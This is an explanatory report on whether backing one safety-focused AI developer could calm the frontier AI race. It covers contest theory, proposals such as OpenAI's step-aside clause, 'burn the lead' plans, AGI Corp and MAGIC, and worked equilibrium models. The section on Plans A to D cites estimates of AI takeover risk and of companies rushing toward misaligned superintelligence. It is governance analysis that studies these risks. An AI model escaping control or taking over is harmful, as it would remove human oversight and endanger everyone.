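# Giving a safety-focused AI developer a head start over its rivals

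## What does it mean to give an AI developer a head start?

Giving an AI developer a head start means helping one company (the favoured developer) in the competition to build the most capable AI systems, while its rivals get no extra help. The backer could be a government, a large investor or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power). Supporters of the policy want to help a safety-focused developer, meaning one that will give up some speed or performance to lower the risk of a disaster. They hope that a company far enough ahead could take the time to make its systems safe, and that its rivals would stop hurrying once they had little chance of catching up.

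Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from economics, which has a large body of theory about giving one side an advantage in a competition. Economists wrote most of that theory for the opposite purpose.

### Why developers hurry

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes them as competing for commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives before the others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold every year since 2020.

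The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses to train and run its models. Gan distinguishes three uses for it: serving customers, capability research (which trains stronger models) and safety research (which makes models less likely to cause harm). The same chips can do all three, so a chip that is running safety experiments is not training the next model. In a worked scenario, Gan assumes that a developer at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. These shares don't describe any particular company.

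The safety tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, define it as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Other papers call it the "alignment tax". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, uses that term for a burden of computation and time that slows development.

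A close race is worrying because it leaves the leading developer little time for safety work. Suppose a developer needs four months of extra testing before it can release a model responsibly. If its lead (the distance, in capability or in months, between the first developer and the second) is six months, it can do the testing and still release first, but with a lead of one month it would fall behind, perhaps to a company that skipped the tests. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk in the present market, where a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. They see a similar pressure on governments that suspect other countries of taking fewer precautions.

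The pressure can also reinforce itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how one company speeds up by spending less on safety, security and impact evaluation, which lowers its competitors' expected ranking and leads them to cut their own spending to catch up. If this race to the bottom goes far enough, the companies invest so little in safety that even the winner barely benefits from winning.

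Part of the trouble is that a company keeps the gains from its own speed but bears only a share of the danger, since a catastrophe would hit everybody. Another part is enmity, which is how bad a developer thinks a rival's win would be compared with a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. A developer that sees its rivals this way will accept a great deal of risk to stay ahead.

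Competition does not necessarily make developers careless, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who claims such an effect needs to establish it in the particular setting. The safety tax also varies by product. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. The tax there is close to zero, so a developer has little need of a lead to cover it. The case for a head start assumes that frontier AI is different, at least for the worst dangers. One reason to think so is that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many of the possible harms fall on third parties, who don't choose which model to buy.

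A government could instead try to slow every developer at once. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, Gan notes, but it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. A practical attraction of a head start is that rivals don't have to agree to it.

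### Contests, head starts and subsidies

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every participant spends effort or money but only the winner gets the prize. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives patent races and job promotions as examples. A firm that loses a patent race does not get its research budget back. AI development fits this description fairly well, although a developer in second place still has paying customers.

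A school prize shows how the pieces work. Ana and Ben are equally able, and the prize goes to whichever of them gets the higher mark in an exam. Every hour of study adds one mark, and neither of them gets those hours back. Because the higher mark wins for certain, this is the kind of contest that economists call an all-pay auction. (Other contest models leave room for luck, so that more effort only improves the odds.)

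Now the teacher announces that Ana will get ten extra marks, whatever she writes. These marks are a head start because they do not depend on her effort. Ben has to study for ten hours just to draw level. If the prize is worth only eight hours of his time, he will not bother, and Ana, who can see this, has no reason to study either. This loss of effort when a contest is too unequal is called the discouragement effect. With two extra marks instead of ten, Ben would still have a reason to study.

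Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, give the standard explanation of the discouragement effect. The underdog's chance of winning falls, so each bit of effort earns her less and she tries less hard, and the favourite then does too. Drugov and Ryvkin also warn that many contest models do not show this effect, so whether it occurs depends on the kind of contest.

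The teacher could have helped Ana in another way, by paying for a tutor who makes each of her hours worth two marks. If Ana does not study, the tutor adds nothing to her mark. If she studies for twenty hours, the tutor is worth twenty marks to her. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, use a formula that covers both kinds of help:

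score = (weight × effort) + bonus

The head start raises the bonus, and the tutor raises the weight. A subsidy on each unit of effort works much like a higher weight, because each mark then costs Ana less.

The two kinds of help affect the recipient's effort differently. As Yu observes, a head start partly replaces the recipient's own effort, so with ten free marks Ana can reach thirty by studying for twenty hours. A subsidy gives her a reason to study more, since each hour now earns her more marks. This difference matters a good deal to a backer who wants the favoured developer to slow down.

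Real-world measures often mix a head start with a subsidy. For example, a backer might well offer a free block of chips and a discount on the rest. A fixed block of free chips is close to a pure head start if the developer uses them for capability research, though it may respond by buying fewer chips of its own. A discount on every chip is a subsidy, and it is worth more the more chips the developer buys. Jensen and colleagues analyse a lower price per unit of compute, so their conclusions about a "subsidy" do not necessarily apply to a head start. Under either measure, the developer can use the chips to train a more powerful model as easily as to test the current one.

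### Compute, contracts and legal privileges

The advantage can take three forms. One is compute, where the backer gives the favoured developer chips, data-centre capacity or electricity, or sells them below the usual price. Cloud providers already do this for selected customers. Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's with C3.ai as examples.

A government can use contracts to favour a developer by buying from it on good terms. The strongest form is a sole-source award, which goes to one supplier without competition. A government can also leave a company out of its purchasing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give US Govt Early Access* reported that the Pentagon had made agreements with seven AI companies for its classified networks, but not with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over guardrails on military use.

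Legal privileges include exclusive licences, quicker approvals, exemptions from rules and early knowledge of what the rules will be. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about a government review framework that officials had worked out with the largest companies and kept private.

A privilege for one company can be hard to tell from a burden on the rest. If only one developer holds a licence to train models above a certain size, everyone else is banned from training them. Contest theorists treat the two alike. Chowdhury and colleagues call a policy that holds back the favourite a "handicap", and they see no difference between handicaps and head starts for modelling purposes, because both arguably change the contestants' incentives in the same way. The affected companies may still see a difference, and so may a court.

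### Reversing the usual advice

The person who sets the rules of a contest usually wants the contestants to try harder, and Chowdhury and colleagues treat this as the default aim in their survey. Their examples include handicaps for strong golfers, extra weight for the favourite in a horse race, and a public university in Brazil that adds 30 points to the admission scores of applicants from public high schools. In each case the organiser helps the weaker side or holds back the stronger one, so that the result stays open and nobody gives up early. Kirkegaard (2012), in *Favoritism in asymmetric contests*, advises giving the weak contestant a head start to raise total effort. In contest theory, a head start ordinarily means help for whoever began at a disadvantage.

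A backer who wants AI developers to race less has to aim for the discouragement effect, which the organiser of a golf tournament tries to prevent, so the help should widen the gap between the contestants. Chowdhury and colleagues call it highly questionable to maximise effort when the effort is harmful or wasteful, and they mention elections as a contest where the designer might prefer less of it.

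The reversal is inexact because the backer wants less effort on speed but more on safety, while a simple contest model has only one kind of effort. The effect of the help also depends on where the favoured developer starts. If the most careful company is in third place, a modest amount of help brings it level with the leaders and makes the race closer, which is what the golf organiser would have wanted. Only enough help to carry it well past them produces the gap that is supposed to make developers race less hard.

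### The argument in five premises

The case for giving one developer a head start rests on five claims.

1. The favoured developer is more careful than its rivals. People disagree about how to measure this. For Jensen and colleagues, a safety-conscious developer is one that believes safety is expensive to achieve, which is not the same as one that minds a disaster more.
2. The advantage gives it a large lead. A few weeks would not be enough if the safety work takes months.
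3. Rivals then race less. They might instead cut more corners or look for a backer of their own.
4. The favoured developer spends the lead on safety. It could also spend it on getting further ahead, or on profit.
5. The backer can limit the advantage or withdraw it. Otherwise a measure that was meant to buy some time may leave one company in permanent control of the technology.

The policy depends on some of these claims more than others. If the third is false but the others are true, rivals will keep racing behind a careful leader, and the first very powerful system may still be safer than it would have been. If the first is false, the backer has only spent money to speed up one of the competitors. If the fifth is false, that might not become clear for years, and by then the favoured developer could be too important to its backer for anyone to take the advantage away. The rest of this report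 examines these claims, starting with who has proposed such a policy and how they would carry it out.

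## Who has proposed favouring one developer, and by what means?

Hardly anyone defends having a backer pick one company because it is careful and help it get ahead of rivals that remain free to compete. Some similar proposals favour a country instead, and others would set up a new institution and outlaw its competitors. One would concentrate development in a single company without requiring that company to be the careful one.

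### Careful projects, and a rival's promise to help them

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* comes closest to proposing a head start for a safety-focused developer. It recommends "successful-but-careful AI projects", alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security, as ways to reduce the risk from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The post is written for people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). It calls its support for such projects highly controversial and notes that its readers often assume they do more harm than good. These readers' doubts deserve some weight because they take the danger more seriously than almost anyone. A careful developer near the frontier also adds competition, which may lead other developers to speed up.

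In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

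Under this clause, a competitor creates the head start by giving up its own attempt and helping the leader's, so nobody else has to grant it. In the exam example, Ben would stop studying and tutor Ana. The weakness is that OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were safety-conscious and how close they were to success, and few companies think a rival is more careful than they are. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit as part of how the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

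It is doubtful whether the promise still stands. Sam Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published on 26 April 2026, set out five principles for the company that do not include the clause. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported the omission as the end of the promise to step aside. Yet the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June 2026. OpenAI seems to have stopped repeating the promise without clearly retracting it, and rivals would be unwise to count on it.

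OpenAI's public argument has also moved away from favouring a single leader. Euronews quotes Altman comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and hoping "for no one to have the ring". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, says commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. It proposes shared safety standards, a way of slowing every developer a little instead of putting one ahead.

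### Building a lead in order to spend it

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the AI Futures Project (a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development), Nick Marsh described four plans that differ in who leads and how far governments get involved. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check that the other is not secretly training stronger models. Plans B, C and D proceed without a strong agreement.

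Plan B needs a committed US government. The plan is to build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI systems that people can still control, and then "burn" the lead by using the time for alignment research done largely by the AI systems themselves. The government would coordinate with willing AI projects and sabotage unwilling ones, such as Chinese projects. So Plan B favours a country, and it does not rely on foreign rivals becoming discouraged.

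Plan C is closer to a head start for one developer, though nobody grants it. One or more companies that are "somewhat concerned about alignment" gather as much compute and power as they can to pull ahead, hoping to use the time they gain for safety later. The government stays mostly uninvolved, and the other companies keep racing. Plan D is a similar race, but the leading company is unconcerned and only a handful of its employees work on the risks.

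Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a similar set of plans and allows ten years for safety work and a slow transition under Plan A, one to three years under Plan B, and two to nine months under Plan C. A company with only two months could not finish the four months of extra testing in the earlier example. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, which assumes the least political will. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on having time.

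Marsh thinks Plans B and C are both much worse than an international agreement. By his estimate, a takeover by AI systems or by people using them is about half as likely under Plan A as under Plan B. His main worry about Plan B is how it ends:

- The United States could use its systems to impose its will on the rest of the world.
- It could hand control to superhuman systems early, before anyone knew whether they were aligned.
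- China might see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps as far as a world war.
- The two countries could make a deal after all, but years of hostile chip production would make it harder to verify.

He also expects Plan B to concentrate power, because leaders could claim strategic reasons for keeping the best models to themselves. He thinks Plan C is even worse. Without government oversight, he considers it extremely likely that at least one company would rush towards a misaligned superintelligence (a system better than the best human experts at virtually everything), and he does not expect the risk of war with China to be much lower.

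Yet Marsh considers Plan C or D the most likely future and Plan A the least likely. People who rank a head start low may still have to make one work, because it could be their only remaining option. Marsh is wary even of preparing for a head start. A law that let the federal government pool compute to extend the US lead might push China towards a deal by making the race look less promising, but it could also make racing more attractive to the United States and give it less reason to negotiate.

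The AI Futures Project eventually recommended the opposite of a head start. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a ban on very rapid progress driven by automated AI research as one of the plan's four principles. If such a ban held, no developer would need a lead to have time for safety.

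The plans' letters have changed since Marsh's post, and "burn the lead" is now Plan C, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that, with a large lead, the leading project under that plan would not have to rush to hand work over to its AI systems and could pause sooner, but it calls such a lead "pretty unlikely". Thomas Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario he co-wrote, that nobody has publicly worked through any of the competing plans in nearly as much depth. The case against burning a lead therefore compares a sketch of that plan with a very detailed account of the alternative its critics prefer.

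### One company with official backing

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which AGI development would stay in private hands, but people, funds and governments all over the world could buy shares, so that even a rival state would have a stake in its success. One version has several competing companies, which is close to the present situation, and another has a single leader that he calls "AGI Corp". Only the single-company version involves favouring one developer.

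In Bostrom's account, governments could help AGI Corp gain a big lead with subsidies, tax breaks and exemptions from regulation. They could also hold back its competitors, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips. AGI Corp might then buy those competitors, since official backing would let it raise money cheaply, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against the purchases. If this were not enough, the government could require a licence to run an AGI project and issue only one, or force the companies to merge. It could also press other countries to ban competing projects.

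Bostrom gives the familiar argument for a single company, that a frontrunner needs enough of a lead to pause for safety work. He also gives the counterargument that if AGI is basically another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers. He remains agnostic between the single-company and multi-company versions, so he does not advocate favouring one developer.

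The conditions on AGI Corp mostly concern its ownership and governance. Bostrom suggests a board that meets unusually often and has its own resources for oversight, and he hopes that charities with a mission to benefit humanity would hold a significant part of the shares. The US government could stop the company from training more advanced models until it met safety and security standards. But he does not require a company to have a record of caution to become AGI Corp. He lists one existing kind of commitment to caution, companies' promises to step aside for a competing project, among the complications of selling shares to the public.

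To reassure investors, Bostrom wants the United States to give up some of its power to seize AGI Corp, which would make the company's advantage harder to take back. He suggests placing data centres in several countries and letting a group of foreign governments switch off the American ones if the US government broke this commitment. The government could still regulate AGI Corp like any other company. But because these measures are meant to make seizure difficult, the government would also struggle to take over the company if it became reckless and resisted.

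### A new institution instead of an existing company

A backer that distrusts every existing developer could create a new one. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that states create a laboratory by treaty and give it the sole right to train the most advanced AI models. All other developers would have to stay under a suggested training limit of 10^24 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). Member states would order cloud providers to refuse larger training runs. Companies that make narrow systems, such as software for reading medical scans, could continue as before.

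This scheme does not depend on discouraging rivals, because it bans them from competing with the consortium. The authors want a ban because they expect a safety tax, meaning that safer designs would lose to unsafe ones wherever the two compete. A consortium that took its mandate seriously would therefore fall behind in an open market. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a worldwide cap on compute for a similar reason, to keep its researchers from being drawn into a race.

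MAGIC would also face an unusually strict condition, more demanding than any placed on AGI Corp. The laboratory would first try to build systems that matched the abilities of existing models and that it could prove to be safe, before slowly making them more capable. If it could not find a proof, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on compute would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. They also acknowledge that gathering safety research in one place might slow it down, and as a compromise they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure. They leave political feasibility aside, which is a large omission because MAGIC depends on powerful states agreeing to close down their own frontier companies.

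Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a middle course between favouring one company and creating a monopoly by treaty. The United States and China would merge a leading company from each side, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their AI investment into the joint lab until it had the largest stock of compute in the world. They do not propose banning other developers, so the lab would have to stay ahead through money, regulatory support and the best researchers. These advantages would amount to a very large head start, in the sense that contest theorists use the term.

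Their main aim is peace. If both countries had the same leading model and roughly equal shares of the compute for running it, neither could use AI to dominate the other. They also expect greater caution once neither government fears falling behind. They do not choose OpenAI or DeepSeek for being careful, and a lab backed by both governments could still hurry if both wanted it to.

### Favouring a country or an industry

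Plans to help a whole country or industry are much more common, and are easy to confuse with plans to help a careful developer because they use the same tools. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed a typical one in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). His model is the programme in which the US government worked with private companies to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. For AI, he wants the government to set targets and tests, fund ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate compute and protect private labs from foreign spies. He predicts that a well-coordinated effort could produce, within a year, an AI system that fits ten years of research progress into one.

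Better security would also please people who worry about safety, since it makes powerful models harder to steal. But Laye wants to move faster than China, and a company would not lose his support by being careless about safety. One way to tell the two kinds of plan apart is to ask whether a developer could halve its safety work and keep all of the help. If it could, the backer is favouring something other than safety.

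The vaccine programme is also an odd precedent for backing a single leader, because it paid several manufacturers when nobody knew which vaccine would work. A government unsure which AI developer was really careful might sensibly fund several too, but it would then be funding a race between them.

### Attaching a safety condition to the help

A backer could offer most of these advantages on the condition that the developer does certain safety work. The backer would then need a way to check that the work was done.

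A cloud provider could offer a discount to a developer that kept every training run below an agreed size. This would be fairly easy to monitor because, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, providers already track the size of their customers' runs. The provider would have more trouble confirming that the developer had used the discounted chips for safety research. Marsh proposes public funding for equipment that would stop a data centre from training new models and let it run only approved ones. He wants it for verifying a deal with China, but a backer might use it to provide compute that a developer could not use to train its next model. Whether a discount would make the developer more careful depends on the size of the safety tax, which a later section examines using the model of Jensen and colleagues.

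In an executive order signed on 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, President Biden directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites where companies could build very large AI data centres, subject to conditions. Companies would have to pay the full cost, bring clean power to match their demand, and evaluate the national-security implications of the models they developed there. Any qualified company could bid, so the order favoured no developer by name. Conditions that any company can try to meet reward caution across the industry, and they give a developer a head start only if most others refuse or fail to meet them.

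President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with another meant to speed up permits for data centres. The new order still offered federal land and added financial support, but it dropped the evaluation of models, a safety condition that had lasted about six months. Projects could qualify through their size alone, for example by committing at least $500 million in investment. A developer that accepts burdensome obligations in return for this kind of advantage has to consider that the next president may give its rivals the advantage without the obligations.

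Priority in procurement gives a government more continuous influence. Bostrom describes how the United States tightly controls weapons makers it does not own by being their main customer, placing its own staff in their factories, and deciding who gets a security clearance. A government that bought most of an AI developer's output could similarly insist on safety testing. But frontier developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so the threat of losing a government contract would worry them less than it would a weapons maker.

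Faster licences are valuable because they save time, and they can be made conditional on something an inspector can see. Marsh mentions "conditional deregulation" as a way to get new data centres built so that workers could quickly install his training-blocking equipment. Approving those buildings first would favour developers that accepted a physical limit on themselves. A licence condition about whether a company's managers really care about safety would be much harder to write.

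Liability protection shields a developer from some of the lawsuits that follow when its product does harm. The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offered developers immunity from certain claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers used their systems, provided that the developers published documents explaining how their models worked and where they fell short. Publication is easy to check. But immunity is an awkward reward for caution because it gives a careful developer less reason to stay careful. The fear of a lawsuit is one of the few things that makes a company pay for harm to other people.

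## When does a head start calm a race, and when does it intensify one?

Whichever of these tools a backer uses, the plan depends on how the developers respond. Economists can calculate the response exactly for the simplest kind of contest, an all-pay auction like Ana and Ben's exam. In that contest, any head start lowers total effort if the two developers are evenly matched. If the favoured developer starts behind, a small head start raises total effort, and only a very large one makes the race calmer than it would be with no head start.

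### Two evenly matched developers

Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each of two developers, and measure effort in the same unit, so that a developer that spends 1 has spent everything the prize is worth to it. The backer gives one of them a head start of h, which lies between 0 and 1. The favoured developer wins if

its own effort + h > the rival's effort

Neither developer can settle on a fixed amount. If the rival knew that the favoured developer would spend 0.3, it would spend either slightly more than 0.3 + h or nothing, and the favoured developer would then want to change its plan. The only stable outcome is for each to choose its spending at random from a range, so that the other can't predict it. The probabilities can represent each company's uncertainty about the other's budget, even though companies don't actually set budgets at random.

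The solution takes four steps.

1. The rival never spends more than 1, because the prize is not worth more than that. The favoured developer therefore never needs to spend more than 1 − h.
2. The rival never spends an amount between 0 and h, since it would be certain to lose. It either stays out or spends more than h.
3. The rival will pick at random between h and 1 only if all those amounts serve it equally well, so an extra 0.01 of effort has to raise its chance of winning by exactly 0.01. This happens if the favoured developer spreads its effort evenly between 0 and 1 − h, which uses up a probability of 1 − h. With the remaining probability, h, the favoured developer makes no effort.
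4. By the same reasoning, the rival spreads its effort evenly between h and 1, and stays out with probability h.

The rival can do no better. If its effort is barely more than h, it beats the favoured developer only when that developer makes no effort, which happens with probability h. The prize is worth 1, so the rival's expected winnings are h and it breaks even, just as it would by staying out.

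The averages follow directly. The favoured developer makes some effort with probability 1 − h, and then spends (1 − h)/2 on average. The rival enters with probability 1 − h, and then spends (1 + h)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives

favoured developer's expected effort = (1 − h)²/2

rival's expected effort = (1 − h²)/2

total expected effort = 1 − h

These formulas agree with Konrad's *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights* (2002), which derives the probabilities to study rulers and managers defending their positions against challengers. They also agree with Siegel's *Head Starts in Contests* (2011), where total effort in a two-player contest equals the value of the prize minus the head start. In Konrad's result, the favoured developer's expected payoff is h and the rival's is zero, so the favoured developer's chance of winning must equal h plus its expected effort.

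| Head start | Favoured developer's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Favoured developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A small head start reduces the favoured developer's effort much more than the rival's. At h = 0.2, the favoured developer's effort falls by 36 percent and the rival's by only 4 percent. In the earlier exam example, if the prize were worth ten hours of study to each student, two extra marks for Ana would lower her average study time from 5 hours to 3.2 and Ben's from 5 hours to 4.8. Ana would use most of her advantage to study less, so her chance of winning would hardly improve.

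The rival's effort barely falls because two changes almost cancel out. The rival stays out of the race a fifth of the time, but when it enters, its average effort is 0.6 rather than 0.5 because it has to overcome the head start. Kirkegaard found the same pattern in a model where contestants do not know how much their opponents value the prize. The disadvantaged contestant is more likely to stay out, but aims higher if it takes part. A backer who hopes to slow rivals down may therefore see a few leave and the rest speed up. Increasing the head start reduces the rival's effort by more than the favoured developer's only once h exceeds 0.5.

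The effect of a head start depends on its size relative to the prize. In Konrad's contest, competition stops once the head start is worth at least as much as the prize. But if the prize then doubles from 1 to 2, a head start of 1 leaves total effort at 1, the same as before the backer stepped in. If a backer commits to a fixed number of chips, rising expectations about AI could cancel the calming effect.

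### When the head start is itself capability

Siegel distinguishes help that only improves a contestant's score from help that adds to what the contestant produces. This distinction is crucial for AI because extra compute can make the favoured developer's system more capable, whereas Ana's extra marks do not mean that she knows more.

If each developer's score is the capability it reaches, the average winning score in the contest between equals is (2 + h³)/3. This is 0.667 without a head start, 0.669 at h = 0.2 and 0.708 at h = 0.5. At h = 1 neither developer makes any effort, but the score reaches 1 because the backer has paid for the whole advance. Total effort falls steadily as the head start grows, but the most capable system is, on average, at least as capable as it would have been without the policy, whatever the size of the head start.

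Help that changes who gets the prize without adding capability avoids this problem. A promise to buy from the favoured developer, or a legal privilege that lets it sell where others cannot, is closer to Ana's extra marks. Of the three forms of advantage, compute is therefore the most likely to bring dangerous capabilities forward, though developers also want it most. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models companies dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it also makes its arrival more dangerous depends on the size of the market.

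Even a head start that adds no capability may not slow the fastest developer. Seel and Wasser (2014) studied two contestants who looked equal to each other and who each privately knew what the prize was worth to them. Any head start lowered their combined effort, but an organiser who wanted to maximise the highest single effort would still give one of them a head start. If the danger comes mainly from whichever developer pushes furthest, it could therefore persist even if the industry's total spending falls.

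### A favoured developer that starts behind

The calming effect described so far depends on the two developers being equal. A careful company may well be the weaker contestant, partly because it is careful. If a safety tax makes each advance more expensive for it, the effect in an all-pay auction is the same as that of a smaller prize. For example, a prize worth 0.6 to the favoured developer and 1 to the rival is equivalent to a prize worth 1 to both, with each step costing the favoured developer two-thirds more.

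Konrad's formulas do not cover this case, because they assume that the contestant with the head start is at least as efficient as the other. Siegel's method does cover it, and starts from each contestant's "reach", the highest score it could achieve without spending more than the prize is worth to it. The rival's reach is 1 and the favoured developer's is 0.6 + h, so the rival has the higher reach until the head start, h, exceeds 0.4.

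When the head start h is at most 0.4, the favoured developer makes no effort with probability 0.4, and otherwise chooses its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 0.6. Its average effort is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, whatever the head start within this range. The rival always takes part and chooses its effort uniformly at random between h and h + 0.6, for an average of 0.3 + h. Total effort therefore averages 0.48 + h.

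When the head start h is between 0.4 and 1, the favoured developer behaves as it did in the contest between equals, with an expected effort of (1 − h)²/2. The rival stays out with probability (h − 0.4)/0.6 and otherwise spreads its effort evenly between h and 1. Its expected effort, including the times it stays out, is (1 − h²)/1.2.

| Head start | Favoured developer's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Favoured developer's chance of winning |
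|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 47% |
| 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The starting figures match Kirkegaard's formulas for two contestants who know each other's valuations. The rival fully offsets a head start of up to 0.4 with extra effort, so the favoured developer is no more likely to win, and total effort nearly doubles to 0.88.

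Total effort returns to its original level when the head start is about 0.69. The race is calmer at that point only because the favoured developer has almost stopped trying. The rival's effort is still 0.44, up from 0.30 originally, and returns to 0.30 only when the head start reaches 0.8. A backer who mainly wants to slow the rivals down therefore needs a larger head start than one who looks at total effort. In this example, that larger head start would exceed the value the favoured developer places on the prize.

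In Siegel's comparison, a contestant that is stronger because it values the prize more spends more than its opponents, while one that is stronger because of a head start spends less. The published version, *Asymmetric Contests with Head Starts and Nonmonotonic Costs* (2014), also stresses that the two kinds of strength have substantially different effects. In the table, they have opposite effects, and the head start has to be large enough to outweigh the rival's stronger desire for the prize.

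The result also does not depend on the developers knowing exactly how much the prize is worth to each other. Kirkegaard's advice to give the weak contestant a head start comes from a model in which those valuations are private. In the same model, giving the strong contestant a head start lowers total effort, at least when the weak contestant's possible valuations are a scaled-down version of the strong one's and the rules do not otherwise hold the strong one back too much.

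### A race with more luck in it

AI development is less predictable than an all-pay auction, since a company may have an unusually good idea or a large training run may disappoint. A lottery is the standard way to include luck. In the simplest of the formulas that Yu analyses, each contestant has a chance of winning equal to

(own head start + own effort) / (sum of everyone's head starts and efforts)

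With two equal developers and a prize worth 1, each spends 0.25 in equilibrium. A head start, h, of up to 0.25 only replaces the favoured developer's own spending. At h = 0.2, for example, it spends 0.05, the rival still spends 0.25, and each is as likely to win as before. Beyond 0.25, the favoured developer spends nothing and the rival spends √h − h, which declines slowly (it is still 0.16 at h = 0.64) and reaches zero only at h = 1.

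If the prize is worth only 0.6 to the favoured developer, that developer's effort is 0.14 and the rival's is 0.23 when there is no head start. A head start raises the rival's effort only slightly, to at most 0.25, and never raises total effort above its level without one, about 0.375. So the sharp peak in the previous table comes from the assumption that the higher effort wins for certain.

Luck also weakens the case for a head start, because a rival with a reasonable chance of a lucky win has less reason to give up. In the lottery, a modest head start leaves the race about as close as it was and saves the favoured developer some money. The backer would have to require the developer to spend the savings on safety, because the contest itself would not make it do so. The actual AI race probably lies between the two models. Developers often release comparable systems within months of each other,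 which suggests that luck and imitation keep small advantages from being decisive. This could change if the first very powerful system gave its owner a lasting advantage.

### A race in which speed costs safety

A backer worried about disasters cares less about how hard developers work than about what they sacrifice in order to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model around that sacrifice. Several teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

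capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team that chose a safety level of 0.7 and won would have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity. With an enmity of 0, it does not mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. All teams have the same enmity towards one another.

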